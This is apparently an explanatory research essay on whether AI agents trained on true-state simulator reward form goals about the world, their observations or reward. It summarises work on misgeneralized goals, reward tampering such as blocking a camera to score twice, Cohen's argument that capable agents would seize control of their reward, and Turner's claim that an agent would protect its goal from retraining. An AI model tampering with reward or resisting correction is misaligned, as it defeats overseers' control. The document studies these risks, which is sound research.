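Training had never required the agents to choose between such objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young checked this with Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent picks A over B is 1/(1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)), so the odds are ten to one that the agent picks an object with a 400-point lead. They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's choices and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This average is for a larger set of about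 298 agents, some of which had trained with distractors, extra objects that had no effect on reward.

An agent's choices therefore mostly fit a single ranking of objects. This doesn't show that the agent has a goal in any richer sense, because habits could also produce a ranking if some visual patterns attracted the agent more strongly than others.

Shape usually had more influence than colour on which new objects the agents pursued, the reverse of what the yellow gem result suggested. Crosses had the most influence, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least. But whether shape or colour mattered more depended on the training goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

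Agents also kept valuing features of earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When two successive goals shared a feature, the shared feature gained value and the new one gained much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red highly, but valued the cross shape far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

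Reward curves can fail to show that an agent is still pursuing something it learned to value earlier in training. When the goal changed, performance often fell and then quickly recovered. For some pairs of goals it did not fall at all, partly because the first stage of training had already taught the agent to pursue a feature of the second goal.

### How the model predicts preferences

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It simulates training on a handful of latent variables, quantities inferred from the agents' behaviour, in place of the network's millions of weights. It works like this:

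1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each of the four colours and six shapes, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest.
2. Represent the agent's preferences by ten latent variables w, and give each object the value v = φ · Sw. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another.
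3. Turn values into choices. With one object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability σ(v) = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). With two, the probabilities of reaching A, reaching B and reaching neither are in proportion to e^(v_A), e^(v_B) and 1.
4. Simulate a training stage by moving w in 100 small steps that increase J = p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the training goal, and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is an entropy term, weighted by τ, that keeps p from going all the way to 1.
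5. If there is another stage, start it from the w that the last one produced.
6. Compare the predicted choices with the real agents' choices, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the mismatch.

The last step fits 57 numbers in total, and the same 57 serve all 298 agents. Without distractors, the gradient in step 4 works out as

∇J = (1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ.

Its direction, Sᵀφ, depends only on the goal's features and S. The factor 1 − τv reaches zero when v = 1/τ, at which point learning stops. So each stage raises the goal's value to 1/τ and divides the increase among features according to how salient they are. If the goal has value v₀ when the stage begins, the total change in w is

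(1/τ − v₀) Sᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖².

We can work through the red cross and red diamond cases using the published values of S, assuming for simplicity that w starts at zero and each stage runs until learning stops. After training on a red cross, a green cross has 67% of the red cross's value and a red circle has 28%, so shape outweighs colour. After training on a red diamond, a green diamond has 39% of the red diamond's value and a red circle has 74%, so colour outweighs shape. The circle's value is higher here partly because the values of S imply that training on diamonds also makes circles more attractive.

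The same arithmetic shows how an early goal can hold back a later one. The table gives the value that red and the cross shape each add to an object, as a fraction of 1/τ.

| Training | Red | Cross shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 |

When the red cross comes second, its color already gives it 42% of its final value, so there is less left to learn and the cross shape gains less. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone that is later added to the light.

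Distractors change the gradient so that an update also lowers the value of their features, in proportion to the probability that the agent goes to them. More generally, episodes that distinguish the two goals correct an agent only if it sometimes makes the wrong choice.

### How much does the order of training matter?

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler ones. The loss in the table below measures how far the predicted frequencies of the three outcomes (object A, object B or neither) are from the observed ones, so a perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. The last column shows the harder test, in which they fitted each model to one-stage agents and then used it to predict the outcomes for two-stage agents.

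| Model | Loss, all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, but with all stages at once | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, but with the last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's history clearly matters, since predictions get much worse when the earlier stage is ignored, but they get only slightly worse when the order of the stages is ignored. Order can matter a lot for particular pairs of goals that share a feature, such as the red cross and red diamond, but it explains little of the overall variation. Brown and Young suggest that their model may also not yet fully capture order effects. Even a model that fitted a separate value for every feature in every agent would have a loss of 0.125, so models that add up the values of an object's features can't improve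 much further.

All of these results come from one type of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single random seed for each agent. Brown and Young attribute shape's advantage to the convolutional network, and other researchers had already found that such networks tend to classify images by shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are a reason to be careful about any single agent here, although patterns that hold across dozens of training histories are harder to attribute to chance.

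### Reward models that read the scoreboard

Networks that predict reward can also learn the wrong thing from a correct reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict a game's true reward from its images. They used recordings of an expert policy labelled with the exact reward, much better data than human judgments would provide.

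In their gridworld, the agent earned 1 for covering a goal block, which was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The correct rule is to check where the block was before the move and whether the agent covers it afterward. The researchers measured which pixels affected the network's output and found that the image from before the move had little effect. The network seemed to predict 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if not, a shortcut that works because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

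Michaud and colleagues confirmed this with images that never occur in the game. The network predicted a reward close to 1 when there was no goal block, and about 0 when there were two goal blocks and the agent was on one of them. Yet new agents trained on the network's predictions earned almost the same true reward as agents trained on the true reward itself, even in a version of the game with two goal blocks. Michaud and colleagues note that if the game contained an object that removed every goal block, an agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to it and earn no true reward.

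Their Atari results bear more directly on the difference between states and appearances. In the submarine game Seaquest, the score display affected the predicted reward more than any other part of the image. It changes as soon as the player scores, so the network could detect a reward from the digits without following the action. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the score updates one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball instead. The labels were correct in both games, but the one-step delay determined whether the network learned about events in the game or about the score display.

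These networks were poor substitutes for the true reward, unlike those in the gridworld. Agents trained on the learned reward scored 712 in Seaquest and 142 in Breakout, while agents trained on the true reward scored 1,746 and 360.

A policy trained on true-state reward may not need a scoreboard, because it doesn't have to predict reward. Its critic does, and if the critic takes images as input that include a progress bar, a status light or a score, it could learn to rely on them for the same reason the Seaquest network did.

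### From two objects to an object and its picture

These experiments show that a correct reward is not enough to give an agent the intended goal, and that the features an agent picks up depend on how salient they are to its network and on what it learned earlier. They don't reveal a general direction in which agents go wrong. Agents favoured shape over colour in one set of mazes but did the reverse in another, and sometimes a different random seed was enough to change the result. The experiments therefore don't provide a rule for predicting whether the robot arm will care about images because they are simpler or about blocks because they earned the reward.

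The agents were also choosing between two features of the world, since the coin and the wall both exist and are both visible in the image. A block in the bin and a photograph of one can look identical, so only a policy that remembers how the image was produced can treat them differently. The agents of Langosco and colleagues, Ramanauskas and Şimşek, and Brown and Young had no memory from one step to the next, so they would have had to behave identically when shown identical images, whatever they had learned to value.

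Other researchers have given agents sensors to tamper with, but in their experiments tampering earned reward during training. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a small gridworld called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent moves objects in view of a camera and is supposed to score only once. If it blocks the camera first, it can score twice. A reproduction, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), found that ordinary reinforcement learning produced this kind of cheating in 91.5% of cases. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained on a reward for an internal state of satisfaction solved a door-and-key maze in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when they had an action that tampered with that reward. Both results show that agents learn to tamper when tampering earns reward, but not what they do after training in which it earned nothing.

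No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on simulator state and then offered it a way to tamper with its sensors. One reason may be that common reinforcement-learning environments assume that the agent cannot influence its feedback, as noted in *REALab* (2020), which introduced a simulator for studying tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides data for spotting tampered measurements, but leaves it to future work to train a policy that has an incentive to tamper.

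## Why might true-state rewards produce goals about the world?

Nobody has run the decisive experiment, so predictions about the robot arm have to be based on arguments about how training produces goals. According to the optimistic arguments, an arm rewarded for the block's true position will probably acquire a goal about the block.

### One variable, many images

One argument is about compactness, and it has three premises:

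1. To act well on varied images, a policy has to work out what is in the scene, so it learns a model in which "block in bin" is a single latent variable.
2. Many different images show a full bin, depending on the light, the camera angle and the position of the arm.
3. Training favours goals that need little machinery beyond what the policy already has.

If all three hold, the cheapest goal to learn is one attached to the latent variable, which is a goal about the world.

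In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) describes what a goal about the world would look like. He models a person as an agent with a causal model of the world and a utility u(X) that depends on the model's variables X. Most of these variables are latent. People infer trees, cars and other people from light and sound, and even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video. The agent can value things it will never observe, such as the happiness of a stranger. It also doesn't need to compute its total utility, only how u changes with the variables its actions affect.

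Wentworth assumes that human values have this form and does not derive it from a learning process. To turn this assumption into a prediction about training, let L(M) be the number of bits needed to describe the policy's world model M, and L(g | M) the number of extra bits needed to specify a goal g given M. If the arm needs M anyway to move blocks, only L(g | M) matters. A world-directed goal then requires only a pointer to one variable in M, while an observation-directed goal also requires an image classifier, applied either to raw pixels or to the images that M predicts.

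The weak point is the assumption that the arm needs a rich model to tell when the bin is full. If the camera and the bin never move, the light is constant and the block is always red, the arm can tell from the average redness of a patch of 20 by 20 pixels. That average is an equally weighted sum of 400 numbers, which a network can easily compute in its first layer. The arm still has to locate the block to grasp it, but it can recognize success from the patch alone. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents took a similar shortcut by relying on a single colour grid. If the bin moves and the blocks come in many colours, no fixed patch is enough, so the compactness argument is much stronger for varied training data.

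However, a goal about a latent variable is not always a goal about the world. Wentworth notes that a person can value the happiness of ghosts, although there are probably no ghosts. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model, and to say what "correspond" means. The arm might have a latent variable for "block inside the bin" or one for "red region surrounded by a dark region". Neither is a raw pixel, and both are equally useful in training, but a photograph of a block in the bin would satisfy only the second.

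Wentworth thinks some latent variables have real counterparts. Trees, for example, recur in many places, and examining one helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern. Solid objects that stay put when out of view seem just as good a candidate.

### What reward does to a policy

Turner (2022) points out in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward scales a policy-gradient update, but the update does not put a concept of reward into the network. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is probably processing information about trash, so the updates strengthen trash-spotting and trash-grabbing. He concludes that the robot will come to steer towards trash being put away. If it later discovers what the button does, it will have no reinforced tendency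 to seek button presses, and so no particular reason to press the button.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want reward, contrary to a common objection. He compares this to evolution, which selected for passing on genes without producing people whose main aim is to do so. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

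This answer counts against reward-directed goals, but it gives less support to world-directed ones, because training in the simulator selects for images of a full bin just as strongly as for a full bin itself. The argument for a goal about the block assumes that the network already processes information about blocks, and not merely about patches of the image.

Turner has since narrowed his claims. In November 2022 he corrected a statement that policy gradients reinforce the computations that preceded the reward, because this is not true in general. A small example shows how it can fail. Suppose the arm decides whether to stop using the score

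ℓ = w_z z + w_x x,

where z is 1 if its model places the block in the bin, x is 1 if the image patch is red, and the probability of stopping is p = σ(ℓ), the logistic function. The gradient of log p is (1 − p)z for the first weight and (1 − p)x for the second. In training z and x are always equal, so both weights receive the same updates, even if the arm initially used only z. If the weights start at 1 and 0 and training adds 4 to the score for a full bin, they end at 3 and 2. An arm that watched someone put a photograph in place would have z = 0 and x = 1, and the photograph would push it towards stopping with two fifths of the force of a full bin.

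Stronger signals also gain influence faster. If x were 2 for a full bin, its weight would grow twice as fast and the image patch would receive 80% of the added influence. Deeper networks give an advantage to computations that already have some influence. When z acts through two weights in a row, contributing a·b·z to the score, the gradient for a is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so the pathway hardly grows if both weights are near zero. Turner's original picture is therefore partly right for deep networks, and what a network has learned before reinforcement learning begins can matter a great deal.

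A note from September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a policy directly without having it search a model for rewarding plans. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition, would take control of its own reward. He also discusses theorems guaranteeing that some algorithms converge to a reward-maximizing policy. An agent with such a policy would cross the world for an extremely rewarding drug, but the theorems assume that the agent explores far more than any real agent safely could.

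### Growing a goal from an existing concept

Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, turns this view of reward into a training plan for an AI that makes lots of diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values. The plan has four main steps:

1. Pretrain a large network on prediction, so that it acquires a concept of diamonds along with its other knowledge. Then train it to imitate people controlling a simulated body, including people who walk to diamonds because they want them.
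2. Reward the robot for approaching diamonds. Its network already represents "diamond nearby", so linking this to "approach" should be one of the easiest changes for training to make.
3. Swap the diamond for a sapphire, some chairs, a white shiny object or a small object, and penalize the robot for approaching. This should weaken cruder rules such as "go to shiny things".
4. Put a diamond at the end of harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess. Diamonds are present whenever the robot earns reward, so the tendency to seek them should grow the most.

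Turner expects that a sufficiently capable agent would then try to protect this goal from further training.

Turner's plan does not need an exact definition of a diamond, because the agent would steer towards typical examples. He also does not expect the agent to look for ways to fool its own diamond concept. It would judge any such attempt by its predicted consequences, which include no extra diamonds. He compares this to a person who wants to spend time with friends and sees that tricking himself into believing he is with them would only lead to daydreaming.

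For the arm, the plan would mean starting from a network that already has a concept of blocks and rewarding it for the block's true position. Every look-alike on Turner's list differs visibly from a diamond, and none is a photograph of one, so his contrast cases would teach the robot to tell diamonds from other shiny things but not from pictures of diamonds. He does suggest changing the scenes until only the diamond concept separates the rewarded cases from the penalized ones, and trainers could add photographs for this purpose. Even in his successful scenario, where the AI's goals are mostly about the world, it also comes to value seeing diamonds and, weakly, the reward itself.

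Nate Soares doubts that the diamond goal would form or last. In *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022), he argues that training focused on diamonds would produce a robot that approaches diamonds without learning to think. Tasks that require thought would also reinforce other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The diamond goal would probably split into goals about glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being close to diamonds. Once the AI reflected on its conflicting goals, what it pursued would depend on how it resolved the conflicts, and Soares sees no reason to expect it to choose diamonds.

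In his reply to Soares, Turner points out that his curriculum includes tasks that require thought. He accepts that the AI would acquire other goals, but asks why they would replace the diamond goal rather than add to it. An AI with a strong diamond goal would reject any plan to adopt values that lead to fewer diamonds. Turner agrees that the diamond goal might fail to form properly, and considers this one of the main ways his plan could go wrong. He regards it as a research question and thinks fairly simple interventions could plausibly solve it.

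Brown and Young's maze agents provide some evidence on the early part of this dispute. The agents acquired several preferences at once, as both Turner and Soares would expect. An early goal sometimes held back a later one, as Turner hopes, although the order of training mattered little overall. A commenter on Turner's plan doubts that such effects would occur in very large networks, where each update makes a smaller change and training may strengthen every useful feature at once. The maze agents were far too simple to reflect on their goals, so they provide no evidence about Soares's worry that reflection would undo the diamond goal.

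### What a capable agent has to know

A policy can have a goal about the block only if it represents the block internally. If general agents need a model of how the world changes, that model contains variables that a goal can be defined over, so general agents should be more likely than narrow ones to acquire goals about the world.

The theorem that general agents encode such a model comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, a paper that also circulates under the title *General agents contain world models*. They consider an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change. A goal is a sequence of conditions to bring about, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of conditions in the longest one. An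 agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If a grasp succeeds with probability 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.14 of the true probability for an agent competent at goals of depth 11, and within 0.045 for an agent competent at goals of depth 101.

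In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals: starting with action a and then having at most k of its next 100 grasps succeed, or starting with action b and then having more than k succeed. A competent agent picks the likelier option. As k rises, its first action switches from b to a near k = 90, so an observer can infer that grasps succeed about 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though they failed completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent concerned only with the next state doesn't need to encode any of these probabilities.

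The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, so a model of its observations is also a model of the state. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with partial observations would have to learn about latent variables.

Cifuentes extended the result to agents that see only observations and may act at random, provided δ is below one half. His guarantee is a little weaker, with an error bound of 0.054 rather than the original theorem's 0.032 for the same grasp and goals of depth 201. It holds even if every state produces the same observation. In his proof, the best strategy after the first action is to move at random, so the agent has to know which outcome is more likely without having to recognize which state it is in.

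The goals in this extension are still about true states. Cifuentes points out that if they were about observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This suggests an advantage for true-state reward, because an agent that must succeed at many tasks defined by states needs knowledge it might not need under sensor reward. The advantage disappears if the two rewards agree throughout training, since they then produce identical networks.

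Even a complete model would not show what the agent pursues, since an observation-directed arm can use one too. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but they caution that this does not show that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

### How much hidden state does reward teach?

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) examines reward-trained agents whose networks carry a memory from one step to the next. The researchers measured how much information this memory contained about variables the agents could not directly observe, including some added variables that had no bearing on the best actions. As the agents improved, the memory contained more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones.

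*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) reports a similar result in a simulated jet engine. The engine's wear changes slowly and is hidden beneath dust and deposits that maintenance can remove. An agent trained with PPO on reward tracked the deposits, because it had to react to them, and discarded information about the wear. A network trained to predict its observations recovered the wear better but was insensitive to the deposits.

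For the arm, the important hidden variable is whether anything lies between the camera and the bin. If nothing ever does in training, this variable has no effect on reward, so reward doesn't train the network to represent it. Training might even erase a representation the network already had. An arm that cannot represent the obstruction will mistake a good photograph of a full bin for a full bin, even if its goal is about the block.

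Pretraining may help. The jet-engine study also trained a network on prediction, froze it, and then trained a policy on top of it with reward. This method matched ordinary PPO on the default reward and recovered the wear better. The result fits Turner's suggestion that a network should learn the concepts before it is trained with reward, although having a concept of wear is very different from having a goal about it.

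A robot that moves through buildings has to keep track of more. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, trained one with PPO in simulation and studied it over 262 episodes in a real building. They fitted probes, small models that read a quantity out of the network's memory. A linear probe predicted the robot's position about six seconds ahead with an average error of 0.77 metres. The error was 0.44 metres when the probe also received the goal and one previous action. Another probe recovered a map of the 3-by-3-metre area around the robot. The memory also affected the robot's behaviour, since its success rate fell from 100% to 75% when the researchers erased the memory every three seconds.

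Reward was not the only source of this knowledge. During training, the network also had to predict the goal's position relative to the robot, and the simulator supplied the correct answers. The robot also received position estimates from its wheels and a laser scanner. When Janny and colleagues replaced the laser-based estimate with one computed from camera images, success fell to 42.9%. They concluded that the reinforcement-learning objective alone does not teach the robot to locate itself visually. They also found no evidence of correct long-term plans in the robot's memory. Reward can therefore teach a network a good deal about hidden parts of the world, but mostly the parts that are useful given its task and other inputs.

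### Does the human case count?

Humans have goals about the world, even though the brain computes its own reward signals from things like pain and eating when hungry. For example, people care about friends they cannot see and strangers they will never meet. If learning from internal signals can produce such goals, learning from the true state of a simulator should be able to as well. Turner adds that people can come to value diamonds without a reward system that precisely defines what a diamond is.

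People also care about their experiences. Turner thinks most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. The human case suggests a mixture of goals, like the one in his diamond scenario.

*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes the brain's reward function from its value function, which the brain learns from past reward and uses to judge plans. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking the drug would produce high reward, but the plan to take it has low value. Some people with an addiction even take medication that makes the drug less rewarding. Byrnes accepts that learned goals can diverge from reward in this way, but sees the divergence as a problem for programmers because it makes an agent's goals hard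 to predict.

He also denies that kindness comes from learning in general. Most people have innate social drives, which make other people's welfare and approval rewarding in themselves. An agent without these drives could understand people perfectly well and still not care about them. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how the brain's reward function produces these drives, so programmers cannot copy them. His objection is strong against the hope that an AI would learn to be kind, but weaker against the claim about world-directed goals, because even a callous person who wants money usually wants real money rather than a convincing picture of it.

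The human case looks different if evolution is the trainer. Evolution rewarded people for leaving descendants, and people acquired drives that only partly serve this end. Commenters on Soares's post disagreed about how badly this turned out. One pointed out that most people in rich countries still want children, despite having contraception and many other interests. Another replied that birth rates tend to fall as education and income rise, and that rates below replacement eventually leave no descendants.

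Neither version of the analogy matches the arm's training very closely:

| Learning process | What earns reward | What reward changes | What the learner pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Surviving descendants | Genes | Food, sex, status and often children |
| Learning within a lifetime | Signals computed in the brain | Connections in the brain | Friends, projects and pleasure, among other things |
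| Training the arm | The block's true position | The network's weights | Unknown |

Evolution resembles the simulator in rewarding actual outcomes, such as having children, rather than the appearance of them. Yet it gave people drives that they can satisfy without having children. Learning within a lifetime works more like the arm's training and can produce goals about the world, but the brain computes the reward from its own signals. If lifetime learning is the better guide, the human case is evidence that learners can acquire goals about the world, but not that true-state reward produces those goals.

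## Why might true-state rewards produce goals about observations or reward?

Pessimists' arguments have mostly concerned agents whose reward comes through sensors or from people's judgments. Some of their premises don't hold when a simulator computes reward from the true state, so we have to recheck each argument for the robot arm. True-state reward weakens the case for expecting a goal about images much more than it weakens the case for expecting a goal about reward.

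### Can training point beyond the sensors?

In the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to train an AI to have goals about particular objects or events in its environment. For example, he says nobody knows a rule for scoring webcam images that would give a high score only when the people outside the picture are safe. He thinks that known methods can at best instill goals that are fairly simple functions of the AI's sense data and reward, and that a sufficiently powerful AI with such a goal would have a reason to seize control of its sensors or reward.

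Yudkowsky accepts that an AI could end up with goals about the environment by accident, as people partly did. His claim is therefore about what designers can achieve on purpose, and he doesn't estimate how often the accident would happen.

The webcam problem disappears inside the simulator because the coordinate check doesn't score images. But Yudkowsky also argues that training hard on an exact and simple objective doesn't put that objective into the AI, and this applies to R(s) too. He contrasts goals with beliefs. An arm that is wrong about where the block is will miss it and lose reward, so training corrects the error, but it doesn't correct a goal that agrees with the reward throughout training.

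Turner replies that nobody knows how to make a trained network reliably care about its camera images or its reward either, so the problem isn't limited to goals about people or diamonds. Since he sees reward as a source of updates and not as the agent's goal, he also doesn't think designers need a reward that would be safe for a powerful AI to maximize.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats sense data as the default, but it doesn't make blocks the default either. Yudkowsky's argument supports a prediction about the arm only if we have a reason to think that functions of sense data are easier to learn than functions of the state. The compactness argument makes that plausible for uniform training scenes and much less plausible for varied ones.

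### A planner that tests where its reward comes from

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a capable planner could have a reason to tamper with its reward even if that reward came from a perfect measure of the world. In a podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* (Hear This Idea), Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

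The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box (the distant hypothesis) or by the number that reaches it (the near hypothesis). The two hypotheses fit the data equally well until something comes between the box and the camera. The agent could arrange this itself, for instance by holding up a card with a 1 on it, and it would then receive a reward of 1, as the near hypothesis predicts. No observation can refute the near hypothesis, because the agent learns about its reward only from the number that reaches it.

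The test can be worthwhile even for an agent that doubts the near hypothesis. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent gives up one step's reward to run the test, and 1,000 steps remain. If the near hypothesis is true, using the card raises the agent's reward by 0.4 per step. An agent that gives this hypothesis a 1% probability expects to gain 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4 and to lose at most 0.6. If only 10 steps remain, it expects to gain 0.04, so the test isn't worthwhile. The expected gain is also 0.04 if 1,000 steps remain but the agent gives the near hypothesis only a 0.01% probability.

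The full argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The table shows how well each assumption holds when a simulator computes the reward from the true state.

| Assumption about an advanced agent | Effect of true-state reward in a simulator |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | None |
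| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | None |
| It has no large inductive bias against the near hypothesis | Less likely to hold if the agent has only ever known the simulator |
| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | Fails, unless a bug lets the agent change the reward from inside the simulator |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out | Less useful to the agent, because designers can argue that no arm movement reaches the reward code |
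| It can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | None |

Cohen accepts that the assumption about inductive bias can fail. An agent that has only seen chessboards would probably believe that the world is a chessboard and that winning brings reward, because it takes much longer to specify a world containing a computer that simulates chess and stores the reward in a memory cell. An arm trained from scratch on a simulated table is in a similar position.

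Cohen doubts that this will protect people from the most capable agents, which will mostly work in the real world and will probably start from pretrained models of it. Such a model already includes computers and memory cells, so the near hypothesis adds little complexity. In deliberately optimistic estimates, he gives a 25% chance that this assumption fails for at least 35% of the very advanced agents that people run without trying to avoid the problem.

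Suppose a robot arm in the simulator can see its own reward and slides a picture of a full bin under the camera. The true-state reward stays at 0, so the arm learns that its reward doesn't depend on the image. But experience can't refute the idea that what counts is the number the reward code produces. The arm can't change that number directly from inside the simulator, so it can't act on that idea until it leaves.

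The arm in the block example doesn't receive its reward, so it can't run these tests. The tests are also useless to a policy that has stopped learning. Cohen agrees that his argument would not apply if learning stopped, but he expects few developers to give up the benefits of continual learning without a good reason.

He also answers the objection that reward shapes agents without becoming their goal. He grants that a chess program could get a great deal of reward by trying only to win at chess. But suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its early rewards to work out what produces reward in each game. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* concludes that such an agent must be deliberately optimizing reward, and that it would find the same strategy useful elsewhere.

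This argument depends much more on the variety of tasks than on the accuracy of the reward. An arm with a single task and no reward input doesn't need the strategy, but one that practises thousands of unfamiliar tasks and sees a score after each attempt may well need it, even if the simulator computes every score from the true state. The argument still has a gap, because an agent can use a score to find out what a task requires without wanting to change the score. An agent that does want to change it will behave the same way until it has a way to tamper, so skill at new tasks doesn't show which kind of agent training has produced.

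### Which goals does selection favour?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a way to compare these goals. It treats a goal as one of many computations inside an AI that can gain or lose influence over the AI's behaviour. A goal is fit to the extent that the actions it motivates cause it to keep or gain influence. To judge a goal's fitness, one draws a causal graph and follows the paths from the AI's actions to the goal's later influence.

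For the block example, the main paths are:

- **In the simulator:** action → block's position → reward → influence. The block's position also determines the image, but the image doesn't affect the reward.
- **With sensor reward:** action → block's position → image → reward → influence.

If a picture of a full bin is within reach, both graphs gain an arrow that runs directly from action to image.

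The image in the simulator is like the reward number in a log file, an example from the essay. Editing the log doesn't change the reward used in training, so an AI that edits it gets no extra reward. But if the AI can't edit the log, it can only raise the logged number by doing the task well, so training will strengthen the goal of raising that number even though the number doesn't affect training. Similarly, training in the simulator strengthens a goal about the image as long as moving the block is the arm's best way to get the right image.

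The table gives the average reward for the arm from the earlier example, which succeeds honestly in 80% of attempts and has a picture that always fools the camera check.

| Goal | No picture within reach | Picture within reach, true-state reward | Picture within reach, sensor reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-directed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Observation-directed | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward-directed, with correct beliefs about the reward source | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

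True-state reward selects against the observation-directed arm once that arm starts using the picture, but the reward-directed arm does as well as any other in every column. Basing reward on coordinates instead of the camera changes what causes reward. In both graphs, though, reward alone determines what gains influence, so an arm that succeeds at getting reward is also selected.

A world-directed goal is therefore at a disadvantage when the reward is flawed. True-state reward removes that disadvantage but doesn't favor a world-directed goal over reward-seeking. If a learning process were initially twice as likely to produce a world-directed goal as a reward-directed one, perfectly accurate reward would leave the odds at two to one. Where the simulator's reward isn't perfect, the reward-directed arm would earn more reward, for example by exploiting a bug in the physics engine or ignoring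 dirt that the simulator doesn't track.

A reward-directed arm can lose reward if it is wrong about where its reward comes from. If it believes its reward depends on a classifier's reading of the picture when it actually depends on coordinates in the simulator, it will target the picture and earn nothing. The resulting update might make it less reward-directed, or might instead correct the belief. The essay describes a similar ambiguity in an AI that loses reward because it won't hardcode the answer to a faulty test. Training might make the AI want to hardcode answers, or might teach it that the developers wanted the answer hardcoded.

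When training favours several goals equally, inductive bias determines which one the AI learns. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that reward-seeking is a simple goal because it applies in every context. An AI that seeks reward only as a means to some long-term aim needs an extra mechanism for noticing when reward no longer serves that aim. If the AI never uses this mechanism during training, it may lose it and come to want reward for its own sake.

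For an arm with one task, the same reasoning favours a goal about the block. "Put the block in the bin" already covers every training episode. A reward-directed arm also has to reason that moving the block brings reward, and that extra step never changes what it does in training. The step could disappear in the same way, leaving an arm whose goal is to get the block in the bin. A small network that has only seen a simulated table also has no concept of training or reward, so it can't pursue reward, however well that goal would perform in training.

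Reward-seeking becomes more plausible when an AI has a general understanding of how people train it and faces many tasks with different reward functions. A separate goal for each task takes up more of the network and doesn't help with an unfamiliar task, while the single goal of getting reward covers them all. Varying what earns reward therefore makes reward-seeking more compact than a collection of goals about objects, even though varying the lighting and camera angle makes a goal about the block more compact than a goal about pixels. A general goal of doing whatever task someone has set would also be compact, and it would earn just as much reward if the reward is accurate.

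"Reward" can also mean several things here. Redwood Research distinguishes three kinds of AI: one that wants a high reward for the whole episode, one that wants a high return on its current action, and one that wants to keep its influence after training, even if that means getting less reward. With a single reward at the end of each episode, the first two behave identically in ordinary use, and making that reward more accurate doesn't distinguish them.

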